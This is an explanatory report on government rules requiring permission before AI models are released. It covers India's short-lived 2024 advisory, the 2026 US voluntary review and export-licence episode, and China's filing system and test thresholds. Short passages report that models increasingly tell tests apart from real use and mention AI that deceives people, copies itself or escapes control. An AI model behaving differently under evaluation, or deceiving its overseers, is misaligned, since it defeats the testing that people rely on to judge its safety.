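# Government permission requirements for releasing AI models, and why they are withdrawn

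## What it means to need permission to release an AI model

A permission rule for artificial intelligence (AI) is a law or official order that bars a developer from releasing an AI model until a government body agrees. It is also called "licensing" or "approval". Governments have had such rules for medicines, aircraft and banks for decades, but only recently for AI. India imposed a permission rule in March 2024 and dropped it after two weeks. The United States required an export licence for two models in June 2026 and lifted the requirement after 18 days. China has kept a registration system since 2023 and has widened its use.

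Most of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. As capabilities improve, a model that was a frontier model two years ago may not be one today.

### From training to release

A model begins as a network of simple calculating units, joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network an enormous collection of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that more than 100 experts helped to prepare.

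A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Lawmakers like it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A common threshold is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, while ten thousand such chips would need about four months.

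The next stage is post-training, in which the developer repeatedly refines and tests the model until the results are good enough. This includes training the model to refuse harmful requests. The developer then builds the model into a product, with a chat window, perhaps web access, and filters that block dangerous questions or answers. Measures such as these refusals and filters are called safeguards. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with an interface and other components. The distinction is awkward for regulators because the same weights can be fairly safe behind one set of filters and much less safe behind another.

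A developer can release a model in several ways. It may offer the public a chatbot, or sell programmers access through an interface that lets their software send requests to the model. In both cases the weights stay on computers the developer controls, so it can monitor how people use the model, tighten the filters or switch it off. It can do none of this if it publishes the weights for anyone to download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the choices into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Companies also use models internally, for their own research and coding, sometimes long before any customer sees them. A rule that covers only public release does not apply to this internal use.

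### One launch under five arrangements

Suppose an imaginary company called Larkfield has finished a model called Heron. It wants to give a few trusted partners access on 1 September and release the model to the public on 1 October. What happens on 1 October depends on which of five arrangements the government uses. They are listed below in rough order of strictness.

Under notification, Larkfield must tell the government about Heron but does not have to wait for an answer. It sends a description and perhaps its test results, and it launches on 1 October even if nobody in government has read them.

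Voluntary review means that officials test Heron before launch, but Larkfield may lawfully decline. The current American scheme is a prime example. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026 as Executive Order 14409, after backing away from an expected order in May (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says developers can give officials access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners". If those partners are due to get Heron on 1 September, the review could start on 2 August. If officials dislike what they find, they can ask Larkfield to wait, but Larkfield may refuse and launch publicly on 1 October anyway.

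Larkfield must file documents and test results with the regulator, and it receives a published number in return. China runs a system of this kind through the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Formally, this is only registration. But if the regulator can delay the filing or ask for more tests, Larkfield can't be sure of releasing on 1 October, and the filing works much like a permission.

Under a permission rule, Larkfield submits its evidence and waits for the government's decision. If the government approves Heron on 20 November, Larkfield launches it that day. If the government refuses, Larkfield either changes the model and applies again or gives up.

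Under a power to recall, Heron launches on time on 1 October, and on 20 October officials order Larkfield to withdraw it. This power comes last of the five because it can take away something that customers already depend on, though it is the least restrictive on launch day. Larkfield can switch off a chatbot quickly, but if it has published Heron's weights, there will be copies on machines it doesn't know about. Bengio and colleagues state that nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that monitoring is also harder, because developers have trouble tracing versions once they spread. Soon after such a model is released, a government can do little about the model itself.

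A government can also use a law meant for something else to get the effect of a permission requirement. An export licence is permission to give a controlled technology to foreign persons, including those inside the country. A company that runs a public chatbot cannot easily tell which users are foreign, so a licence requirement can force it to shut down the product for everyone. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, says this happened to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, and calls the American arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". That description is partly right, because a company will hesitate to decline an invitation to testing from officials who hold such a power. Cato Institute staff also argue that companies that refuse the tests will likely face retaliation. This case does not show that, because by their own account Anthropic said it had worked with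 officials to test the model before the controls were imposed.

### The working parts of a permission rule

A permission rule has to specify which models it covers (the trigger), what evidence the developer must submit, which body decides, the deadline for that decision, the penalty for releasing a model without permission, and where a developer can appeal a refusal.

Whether a model needs permission can depend on a number, a test or a word. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed American proposal modelled on aircraft certification, would require permission when a developer plans to use a large amount of training compute, so the developer would need one permission to train and another to release. Executive Order 14409 relies on a classified test of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as a "covered frontier model". India's rule depended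 on whether a model was "under-tested", India's own term, which has no agreed technical meaning. No standard sets how many tests a model needs, or which ones, so a developer could reasonably read the term as covering every model or almost none.

Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, the regulator lists its evidence requirements during training, and the developer plans experiments to meet each one. Who runs the experiments is a separate choice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three American proposals, under consideration in December 2026, that differ on this. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, while the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would rely on independent verification organisations. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. An older framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley gave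 licensing to an independent oversight body, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

A law that sets a deadline for the regulator's decision also needs to say what happens if the regulator doesn't respond in time. Under the 1938 US drug law, the regulator had 60 days to refuse a drug, and the seller could go ahead if it did not object. Without a rule like this, a slow regulator can keep a product off the market without ever refusing it.

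Fines may be a weak penalty. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that large technology firms often budget for them each year, whereas a drug company that fails to win approval cannot sell its drug.

A right of appeal is the part of a permission requirement that drafters can most easily forget. Cato Institute staff dislike licensing in any form, but they think a system set up by Congress would be better than the present American one because officials would have to publish reasons and hear challenges. Outsiders can hardly challenge a standard they cannot read, and the White House had not published its voluntary testing framework by 10 September 2026, after finalising it in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered in mid-October, in *The Many Open Questions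 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*.

### The comparison with medicines

Supporters and opponents of permission rules for AI both compare them to the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering allowing the release of advanced models only after they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug".

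The American system of drug approval grew out of a mass poisoning in 1937. The firm S. E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. *Certified Safe* recounts that the mixture contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and that more than 100 people had died by the time inspectors retrieved what was left. A 1938 law then required sellers to submit evidence of safety before they could sell a new drug. After thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, amendments in 1962 gave the regulator 180 days instead of 60 to review a drug and introduced trials to show that a drug was effective as well as safe. The 1938 law was the more important change because it put the burden of proof on the seller.

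Political scientists call this approval regulation. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as required testing combined with a veto, which the regulator exercises based on the test results. For example, a drug maker tests a molecule on animals, then on healthy people for basic toxicity, then on patients for safety and benefit. It then submits an enormous dossier, which FDA reviewers take 6 to 10 months to decide on. The testing and the veto strengthen each other. The regulator's bar is usually higher than the firm's own, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would, and it has reason to behave well because it will need approval for future drugs. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the decision. Approval regulation also produces knowledge. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, whose argument the AI Now Institute takes up, holds that we knew little about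 how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the drug approval model carries over simply to AI. A molecule stays the same after approval, but people further down the chain can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, which makes it unclear whether the approval still applies. Toxicologists know to check a drug's effects on the liver and have the statistics to estimate how likely damage is, but nobody has a comparable list of what to check in frontier models. A model that fails its tests also remains a file that someone could steal, while a failed drug does no harm in storage. Even for drugs, oversight weakens after approval. Companies owed 85 follow-up studies on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26. The two researchers think better testing and experience with other rules might ease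 these problems, and they expressly decline to call the idea impossible.

### The arguments for and against

The case for requiring permission is that damage from a powerful model may come fast, fall on people who never used it, and be hard to undo, and a fine afterwards does little good if the damage can't be reversed. A hosted model can reach all its users on launch day. Anthropic gave Mythos only a restricted release in April 2026, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes the model's reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own. *Certified Safe* adds that developers get the rewards of a launch while the risks spread to everyone else, and that developers that stop to test can fall behind competitors. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why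 an independent agency and why the FDA*, therefore proposed requiring a government licence for wide deployment, and possibly for development too.

Opponents of permission requirements object first that a model helps nobody while it waits for approval. They also worry about who would gain power. The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, from the newsletter Out of Control, argues that large firms can afford lawyers and withstand delays while start-ups and university laboratories cannot, so the rule would protect the companies it was meant to restrain. It also treats a model as a tool for producing speech, which would make a permission rule look like a prior restraint, or advance censorship, which American courts rarely allow. That analogy is open to doubt when a model is dangerous because it can break into computers, but it is still reasonable to worry about officials who can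 delay a product that millions of people use to read and write.

The objection that tests are weak is harder to answer. A drug regulator's veto is worth having because drug trials are informative. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models' performance in tests before release does not reliably predict their performance in use, and that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of AI with the stress tests that examiners ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. If the tests are poor, a permission rule can delay harmless models and give official approval to dangerous ones. Supporters can reply that without a rule nobody has much reason to build better tests. The history of medicines partly supports this, although better drug tests took decades and two disasters to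 develop.

### The cases by date

The dates of the state laws and the export directive follow CSIS.

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | China | Rules for public generative AI services take effect, with filing |
| September 2023 | United States | Blumenthal–Hawley framework proposes licensing |
| 1 March 2024 | India | Advisory requires permission for "under-tested" models |
| 15 March 2024 | India | New advisory drops the permission requirement |
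| September 2024 | California | Governor Newsom vetoes S.B. 1047 |
| September 2025 | California | Governor Newsom signs S.B. 53, a disclosure law |
| December 2025 | New York | Governor Hochul signs the RAISE Act, a disclosure law |
| 2 June 2026 | United States | Executive Order 14409 sets up voluntary review |
| 12 June 2026 | United States | Export licence requirement on Fable and Mythos |
| 30 June 2026 | United States | Government lifts the requirement |
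| December 2026 | United States | MONITOR Act proposes approval before release |

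## India's permission rule of March 2024 and its replacement two weeks later

India's requirement for permission to release AI models was one clause in a two-page "advisory" that the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent to internet companies on 1 March 2024. An advisory is official guidance that a ministry can issue without going to Parliament or amending any regulation. Most of this one dealt with misinformation and other unlawful content. MeitY dropped the permission clause on 15 March.

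### From deepfakes to Gemini

The ministry had started with deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures, recordings and videos made with AI. In November 2023 it asked the largest social media companies to take down a deepfake within 24 hours of a complaint from the person affected (Sinha, 2024, *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*). On 26 December it wrote to all "intermediaries". In Indian law this means anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records for somebody else, or provides a service connected with those records. Internet providers, search engines, online marketplaces and social networks are all included. The official press release, which appears in CRN India's *MeitY issues advisory to all intermediaries to comply with existing IT rules*, presented the December advisory as applying rules already in force. Companies had to tell users clearly what content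 those rules prohibited. MeitY told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that it wanted "100% compliance".

In February 2024 someone asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. It replied that Modi had been accused of pursuing policies that some experts characterised as fascist. A journalist pointed the answer out to Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology. Within 12 hours, according to the Indian news site The Wire (2024), Chandrasekhar called it a direct violation of Rule 3(1)(b) of India's 2021 internet rules and of several criminal provisions. That rule requires intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to stop users from posting things such as knowingly false information, and it is hard to see how Gemini's answer broke it. The Wire saw the controversy as a complete change in the government's attitude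 to AI.

The advisory came soon afterwards, with a general election approaching and Chandrasekhar standing for the governing party. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the senior minister, defended it with an apparent reference to Google: "Some people came and said sorry we didn't test the model enough." Gemini probably affected the advisory's timing and severity more than its basic idea. *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024), by the law firm AZB & Partners, cites a press report from early January that MeitY might amend Rule 3(1)(b) to cover AI models if its planned Digital India Act took too long.

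### What the 1 March advisory required

MeitY's advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), is addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms", of any size. "Intermediary" has the legal meaning given above, but neither the Act nor the Rules define "platform".

The permission clause covered "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, large language models and generative AI, along with "software(s) or algorithm(s)". Anyone making these available to users on the "Indian Internet" needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India". Read literally, the clause might also have applied to unreliable software that did not use AI, such as a spreadsheet program.

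The phrase "under-testing" could mean that a model was still being tested or that it had not been tested enough. A developer may test a model heavily for months and still call it a trial version. MeitY seems to have noticed the ambiguity, because the 15 March text uses "under-tested" instead. The word "unreliable" is just as unclear. Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, points out that even the most widely used AI tools make errors, so a cautious lawyer would have had to advise that the clause covered every language model on the market.

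The clause also took effect immediately and covered the "use" of a model as well as its availability. MeitY made no exception for models already in service, so, read literally, the clause required permission for chatbots that Indians had been using for a year.

A company that wanted to comply would then have looked for instructions on how to apply, and there were none. Set against the working parts that any permission rule needs, the advisory looks like this:

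| Part of the rule | What the 1 March text provided |
|---|---|
| Who must apply | "Intermediaries / platforms", the second term undefined |
| Which models | "Under-testing / unreliable", undefined |
| Evidence to submit | Blank |
| Who decides | "Government of India", with no office named |
| Deadline for a decision | Blank |
| Penalty | Possible prosecution for breaking the IT Act or Rules; none specifically for releasing without permission |
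| Appeal | Blank |

The other clauses were more specific. Companies had to label the models in question with the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of their output, and could use a "consent popup" to tell users the same thing. Their terms of service had to warn users that they could lose their accounts or be punished for dealing in unlawful content. Companies also had to ensure that their systems did not permit "any bias or discrimination" or threaten "the integrity of the electoral process". Tripathy doubts that anyone could comply fully with the clause on bias. Most Indian languages give nouns a gender, for example, so a method for finding bias in English can't be applied to them unchanged.

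The clause on metadata, information embedded in a file about where it came from, was perhaps the most demanding. It applied to any company whose software could produce text, sound or images that might serve as misinformation or a deepfake. The company was to attach a permanent label or identifier that could be used to show that its tools had made the item, or to identify the user and the "first originator". Tripathy notes that tracing the origin of messages had already caused technical problems for WhatsApp.

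The advisory also required every intermediary to send MeitY an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days, by 16 March. This was the advisory's only deadline, and it applied to companies. MeitY replaced the advisory on 15 March, the day before the reports were due.

### Objections and exemptions

Start-up founders and investors quickly objected. Bindu Reddy, chief executive of Abacus AI, complained that a company would need approval merely to deploy a small open-source model, and predicted that the paperwork would help India's monopolies. Pratik Desai, the founder of Kisan AI, had worked on AI for Indian farming for four years and was training a low-cost model to recognise crop pests and diseases. He called the news "terrible and demotivating". Aravind Srinivas of the search company Perplexity called it a "bad move by India". Others called it a new "licence raj", a reference to the system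 of industrial permits that India began to dismantle in 1991.

Ministers responded by narrowing the rule in public statements. On 4 March Chandrasekhar wrote on X that only "significant" and large platforms would need permission, and that start-ups would not. On the same day Vaishnaw said the advisory would not apply to platforms in health care or agriculture, and that it was advice to "test your model before launching", not a "regulatory framework", according to Inc42's *Amid Outcry From Startups, Centre Exempts Healthcare, Agri Platforms*.

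The document contained none of these exemptions, which also raised new problems of definition. AZB & Partners note that some start-ups have very large user bases. The closest legal term is "significant social media intermediary", which Tripathy describes as a social network with 5 million registered users in India. If ministers meant that, it is unclear whether the rule would have covered Gemini, which is not really a social network.

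The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objected to any sorting of companies by size. It compared Gemini with Krutrim, a newly launched Indian chatbot that gave many inaccurate and made-up answers but drew much less attention. A rule that applied only to large platforms would not cover an unreliable chatbot from a small firm.

There was also a political objection, which the exemptions did not address. Apar Gupta, a lawyer, asked whether a minister should hold powers over online content at all, or whether an independent body outside the ministry should. The advisory made this question more pressing because a politician had just declared a chatbot's answer about his own party leader unlawful, and his ministry now wanted to decide which chatbots the public could use. Even with start-ups exempt, the most widely used models were still subject to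 the ministry's decision shortly before an election.

### Whether MeitY had the power

The ministry's legal basis was section 79 of the Information Technology Act 2000 (the IT Act), which protects intermediaries from liability for what users post if they observe "due diligence". The 2021 Rules, which the government made under the Act, set out what this requires. An intermediary must publish a list of prohibited content, remind users of it at least once a year, and make reasonable efforts to keep such content off its service. If someone posts a defamatory video on a social network, the injured person can normally sue the user but not the network. But the network can also become liable if it has neglected its duties under the Rules.

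Chandrasekhar used this to present permission as a benefit. He wrote on 4 March that asking for permission was an "insurance policy to platforms who can otherwise be sued by consumers". In other words, a company that put an untested model on the public internet risked prosecution and the loss of its immunity, but could protect itself by asking the government first.

Sinha could find no provision that lets the government grant such protection. Mishi Choudhary, another lawyer, asked how the state could insure one private party against a lawsuit by another. If permission was valuable insurance, it was also odd to deny it to start-ups, which can least afford to be sued.

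It is also doubtful that a chatbot's developer has this immunity. Section 79 covers third-party content, and a chatbot's answers are arguably the developer's own. If a court agreed, the developer would have no immunity to lose, and the diligence rules would not govern the chatbot's answers. The Internet Governance Project notes that the 2021 Rules do not explicitly include AI models in the definition of an intermediary, and expected that companies might challenge the advisory in court for this reason. Tripathy, by contrast, treats ChatGPT's developer as an intermediary to which the advisory applies directly.

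Whatever the answer to that question, the more basic argument against the permission clause is that the ministry had no legal power to impose it. A ministry can require a licence only if a statute, or a rule made under one, gives it the power. The IT Act contains no power to license AI models, and Rule 3 does not mention testing or permission. Sinha writes that an advisory has no statutory force and only clarifies existing law. The permission clause had no existing law to clarify, and Tripathy calls it arguably an overreach. When Sinha wrote, 17 petitions before Indian courts also challenged the constitutionality of the Rules themselves.

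Tripathy's partial reply is that a company that ignores a non-binding advisory may still have breached the diligence duties the advisory explains, which the government can enforce. This seems right for the clauses on misinformation, which largely restate Rule 3. But it doesn't apply to the permission clause, because Rule 3 contains no duty to seek permission.

The advisory might have worked without legal force, because a large company with much at stake in India may well obey guidance that it could defeat in court. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *India Drops Plan To Require Approval For AI Model Launches* said the ministry had conceded that the advisory was not legally binding, but had called it the "future of regulation" and said that it required compliance. Even if companies complied, the ministry would still have lacked the legal power to make them do so.

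### What changed on 15 March

The new advisory replaced the old one entirely. The law firm AZB & Partners presumed that industry concerns were the reason. According to TechCrunch, MeitY did not put either text online, so much of what the public knew came from reporters and law firms that had copies.

| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission | Required for "under-testing / unreliable" models | Dropped |
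| Status report | Due within 15 days | Dropped |
| Warning label on such models | Required | Kept, and extended to further development on them |
| Consent pop-up | Suggested | Kept, with equivalent mechanisms allowed |
| Unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | Extended to other laws in force |
| Bias and elections | Systems must not permit bias or threaten elections | Kept |
| Metadata | Identify the tool, or the user and first originator | Identify the tool, and whoever later changes the content |
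| Addressees | All intermediaries and platforms | The same |

Under the new clause, quoted in Deccan Herald (2024), companies could offer under-tested models "only after appropriately labelling" their possible unreliability. MeitY still did not define "under-tested" or "unreliable", as the law firm JSA complains in *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024). But the vagueness now mattered much less, because a developer unsure whether its model counted as unreliable could add the label. Under the 1 March rule, the same doubt could have kept the product off the market. The legal site IPRMENTLAW wondered whether the small notice that ChatGPT already displayed would be enough, and Tripathy thought minimal disclaimers would be.

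The 15 March advisory was broader in other respects. The largest change is the extension to "other laws in force", by which MeitY asks companies to keep their users from breaking any Indian law with the help of AI. JSA also lists the application to all intermediaries as an extension, though the 1 March text had the same addressees. MeitY left the ministers' oral exemptions out of the new text, so a start-up that Chandrasekhar had exempted on 4 March was covered again on 15 March, although only by the duties on labels and content. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, believes the consequences of non-compliance widened too, but this is doubtful because MeitY had already threatened intermediaries, platforms and users with prosecution in the 1 March text.

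Readers disagree about the new text's metadata clause. TechCrunch reported that companies no longer had to identify the originator of a message, while JSA thought they had to identify both the originator and anyone who made changes. The wording in Outlook Business' *Govt Removes Permit Requirement For Untested AI Models; Calls For Labelling Content* fits TechCrunch's reading better because it mentions only the company's tools and the user who makes a change. The law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan called the end of prior approval a relief to developers and a realistic approach based on disclosure. It also noted that the government still had not amended the Rules themselves.

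### Whether the reversal showed flexibility

*India's Nimble AI Approach*, written by Nachiappan for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, cites the episode as evidence of the government's "nimbleness and agility". In this account, MeitY introduced a permission rule, heard that it would hurt start-ups and favour large firms, and within two weeks replaced it with a lighter rule that kept some protection against deepfakes. IAPP also approves, calling the ministry's approach "rather balanced".

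MeitY replaced the rule in two weeks, while many governments take years to repeal a bad one, largely because it had so little to undo. It had not named an office to receive applications or set any tests, and it did not need to amend a statute. Nachiappan lists the gaps in the 1 March text, most of which a short consultation would have exposed before any company had to worry about compliance.

Writing on 6 March, Sinha compared the rule to India's draft National Encryption Policy of 2015, which the government withdrew within a month and blamed on a junior officer's drafting. Sinha thought the government was "bullish rather than contrite" this time. Chandrasekhar had just complained on X about "noise and confusion" from people who should know better. Nine days after Sinha wrote, MeitY withdrew the permission requirement, making the two cases more alike than Sinha could have known. The ministers'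 confidence in the first week also suggests that they were not running an experiment.

### India's position since

India has not reintroduced a permission rule. In the India AI Governance Guidelines, published in November 2025, MeitY preferred existing laws and voluntary measures to a new AI statute. But the ministry has continued to govern through advisories. On 29 December 2025 it told platforms to review their handling of unlawful content and, Northeast Herald reported, reminded them that their immunity under Section 79 depends on due diligence.

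Pressure for stronger oversight grew in 2026. In September, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that incidents involving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had renewed the debate over binding oversight and independent testing. Ministry sources saw no reason for India to slow down and said that a duty to report such incidents already existed, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). But on 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month on regulating AI, including safety and deepfakes, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

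Before any such paper appeared, India's computer security agency, CERT-In, published guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems, which sort the systems into four risk tiers. Unlike the ministers' promises of 2024, the guidelines give small firms and start-ups no relief from the requirements for high-risk and critical systems. Less has changed in how binding the rules are. Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026) found no legal basis, starting date or consequence for non-compliance in the guidelines.

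The government may now be returning to the idea of checks before release. On 16 November Akila News (2026), a regional Gujarati-language paper citing an unnamed source, reported that the government was considering mandatory safety testing before powerful models reach the public. Companies, experts and citizens would have about 60 days to comment; there was no such comment period in 2024. It is unclear from the report whether officials would have to approve the test results or only receive them, and only a requirement for approval would be a permission rule. The consultation paper was still not out on 6 December, and the ministry was citing developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

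## How China's filing system works

China's rules had been in force for six months when India issued its advisory on 1 March 2024, and a Chinese standards committee had published detailed test criteria the day before. The CAC, the Chinese regulator, reported in a notice on 20 November 2026 that 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing and 955 applications had completed a lighter registration by 31 October 2026.

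### Three procedures with similar names

China has three procedures, though English-language accounts often describe a single "registry". For this report, the most important difference between them is whether a company has to wait before releasing a model.

Algorithm filing is the oldest part of the system. Under the rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, a provider must report its name, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment "within 10 working days of providing services", so the filing is due after launch (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2022). The authorities then have 30 working days to issue a number if the papers are complete, or to explain what is missing. This process is close to simple notification. In January 2023, rules on "deep synthesis", a Chinese legal term for AI-made text, images, sound and video, extended algorithm filing to companies that offer such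 services and those that supply the technology, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026).

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) introduced service filing and took effect on 15 August 2023. The process includes a safety assessment, and the CAC handles the final stage. Most of the argument about whether China "approves" AI models is about this procedure. From here on, "filing" alone means service filing.

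Registration is for applications that call a model somebody else has already filed. A travel app that sends its users' questions to a filed chatbot model would normally register.

| | Algorithm filing | Service filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | 2022 algorithm rules, 2023 deep synthesis rules | 2023 Interim Measures | CAC practice under the Measures |
| When | Within 10 working days after launch | Before launch, in practice | Before launch, in practice |
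| Who handles it | National or provincial office | Provincial office, then the CAC | Local office |
| Time | Up to 30 working days | About 2 to 5 months | About 2 to 3 months |

The requirement to file before launch seems to come more from the regulator's practice than from any clear statement in the Measures. Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment under "relevant state provisions" and to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules, which set a deadline after launch. It doesn't state that a service must wait for a filing number. Yet *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's study of more than 6,000 filing records, treats filing before launch as compulsory for every public-facing model since 2023. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, ChinaTalk's history of the registry, reports that its sources repeatedly described the procedures as "poorly formalized and constantly changing".

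### From a finished model to a published number

Suppose a start-up in Beijing has trained its own model and wants to offer it to the Chinese public as a chatbot.

A start-up first has to work out whether the rule applies. Article 17 of the Measures covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase taken from older internet rules that the Measures don't define. It fits a social network better than a chatbot, which talks to one person at a time, but in practice a public chatbot needs a filing. A model used only by the start-up's own employees does not. The rule is less clear for sales to other businesses, and AppInChina's *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration*, a commercial guide for app developers, advises judging closed business services case by case.

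The start-up then assesses itself or pays an outside firm to do it. Under *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document that the standards committee TC260 wrote to support the Measures, the assessor marks each requirement "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. The start-up can submit a report with failures if it explains them and describes either a substitute measure or a plan to comply. The company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person in charge of the assessment's legal part must all sign an in-house report. A legal representative who also holds one of the other roles can sign in both capacities.

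The start-up submits its papers to the cyberspace office of its province or city. Beijing's office answers filing enquiries by telephone on working days from 9:30 to 11:30 and from 14:30 to 17:00, according to the Beijing news site Qianlong (2026). The filing is complete only when the CAC accepts it at national level. The CAC then publicly lists the service with its filing number. The start-up and anyone who builds an application on the model must show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page.

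Qian puts the usual wait for a newly developed model at two to five months, though cases vary widely. If the start-up submits everything on 1 March, it can expect its number between May and August. According to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), Beijing officials said in February 2026 that "one-on-one" guidance had cut the average to two months. These figures are averages and estimates. The Measures set no deadline for a decision on a service filing and do not treat silence as consent.

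### What the tests require

TC260's document set the numerical thresholds in February 2024. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and keeps the main thresholds. The "T" means the standard is recommended, not mandatory, but its introduction gives filing and registration as its purpose.

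| Test | Minimum material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of answers | Bank of 2,000 questions on 31 risks, at least 1,000 drawn at random per check | 90% of answers free of all the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of 500, at least 300 drawn | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | Bank of 500, at least 300 drawn | Refuses at most 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items drawn at random | 96% acceptable |
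| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Each source of training data | Random sample | Excluded if over 5% is "illegal and unhealthy" |

The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it should update weekly, and refreshes its question banks monthly.

The limit on refusals prevents developers from using the easiest way to make a chatbot politically safe, which is to have it decline anything that sounds political. The bank of questions the chatbot must answer has to cover 13 subjects, nine of them about China itself: its political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot that refused to discuss these subjects would fail, and other tests check that its answers are acceptable.

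The 90 per cent mark applies to all 31 risks together, so a model can reach it despite terrible results on some of them. If a bank of 2,000 questions had 50 on terrorism, the minimum allowed, a model that gave unacceptable answers to all 50 and did perfectly on the rest would score 97.5 per cent. The company also writes the questions and marks the answers. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risk questions to improve the model during training and then testing it again, but it does not require the test questions to be different from the training questions. A company can therefore train its model on the same questions it uses to test it.

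Outsiders can check whether a company meets the standard. Under its appendix, assessors should enter test questions into the service, sample the company's records, and interview the person responsible for intellectual property. Officials may use the same methods. But CSET, which published English translations of both documents, thinks it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter parts of the 2025 standard, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

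The new standard also drops some rigid rules. In 2024 TC260 told companies to act against a user, for example by suspending service, after three harmful inputs in a row or five in a day. Companies now choose how many harmful inputs trigger action. The 2024 text also required anyone building on another firm's base model to use one that the authorities had already filed. The 2025 requirements omit this clause, but an application still needs a filed model to qualify for registration. The new standard also adds a section on models that run on a user's own device, which must contain a keyword filter and keep safety logs.

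### Politics and dangerous capability

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", nine are types of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, seven concern the rights of other people, and two apply to sensitive uses such as medical advice, where answers must be accurate and useful.

How much of this is political depends on how broadly the term is defined. Three of the eight risks in the first group are political in a narrow sense: incitement to subvert the state, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism. Two more, "false and harmful information" and "other content prohibited by laws", can easily cover political speech. The remaining three are terrorism and extremism, ethnic hatred, and violence and pornography, which regulators in many countries restrict. The standard requires at least 50 questions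 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and only 20 for each of the other 14, so the first two groups account for 850 of the 1,130 questions it assigns to particular risks.

None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, and no test measures whether a model can break into computers, help someone make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. TC260 came closest in its 2024 document, where it told providers in one sentence to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that can deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass mark for these risks, and the requirements of the 2025 standard do not repeat the sentence. A request for a weapon recipe might fall under national security or terrorism, but the test would then be whether the model produces forbidden text. Nobody is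 required to test what the model could do without its safeguards.

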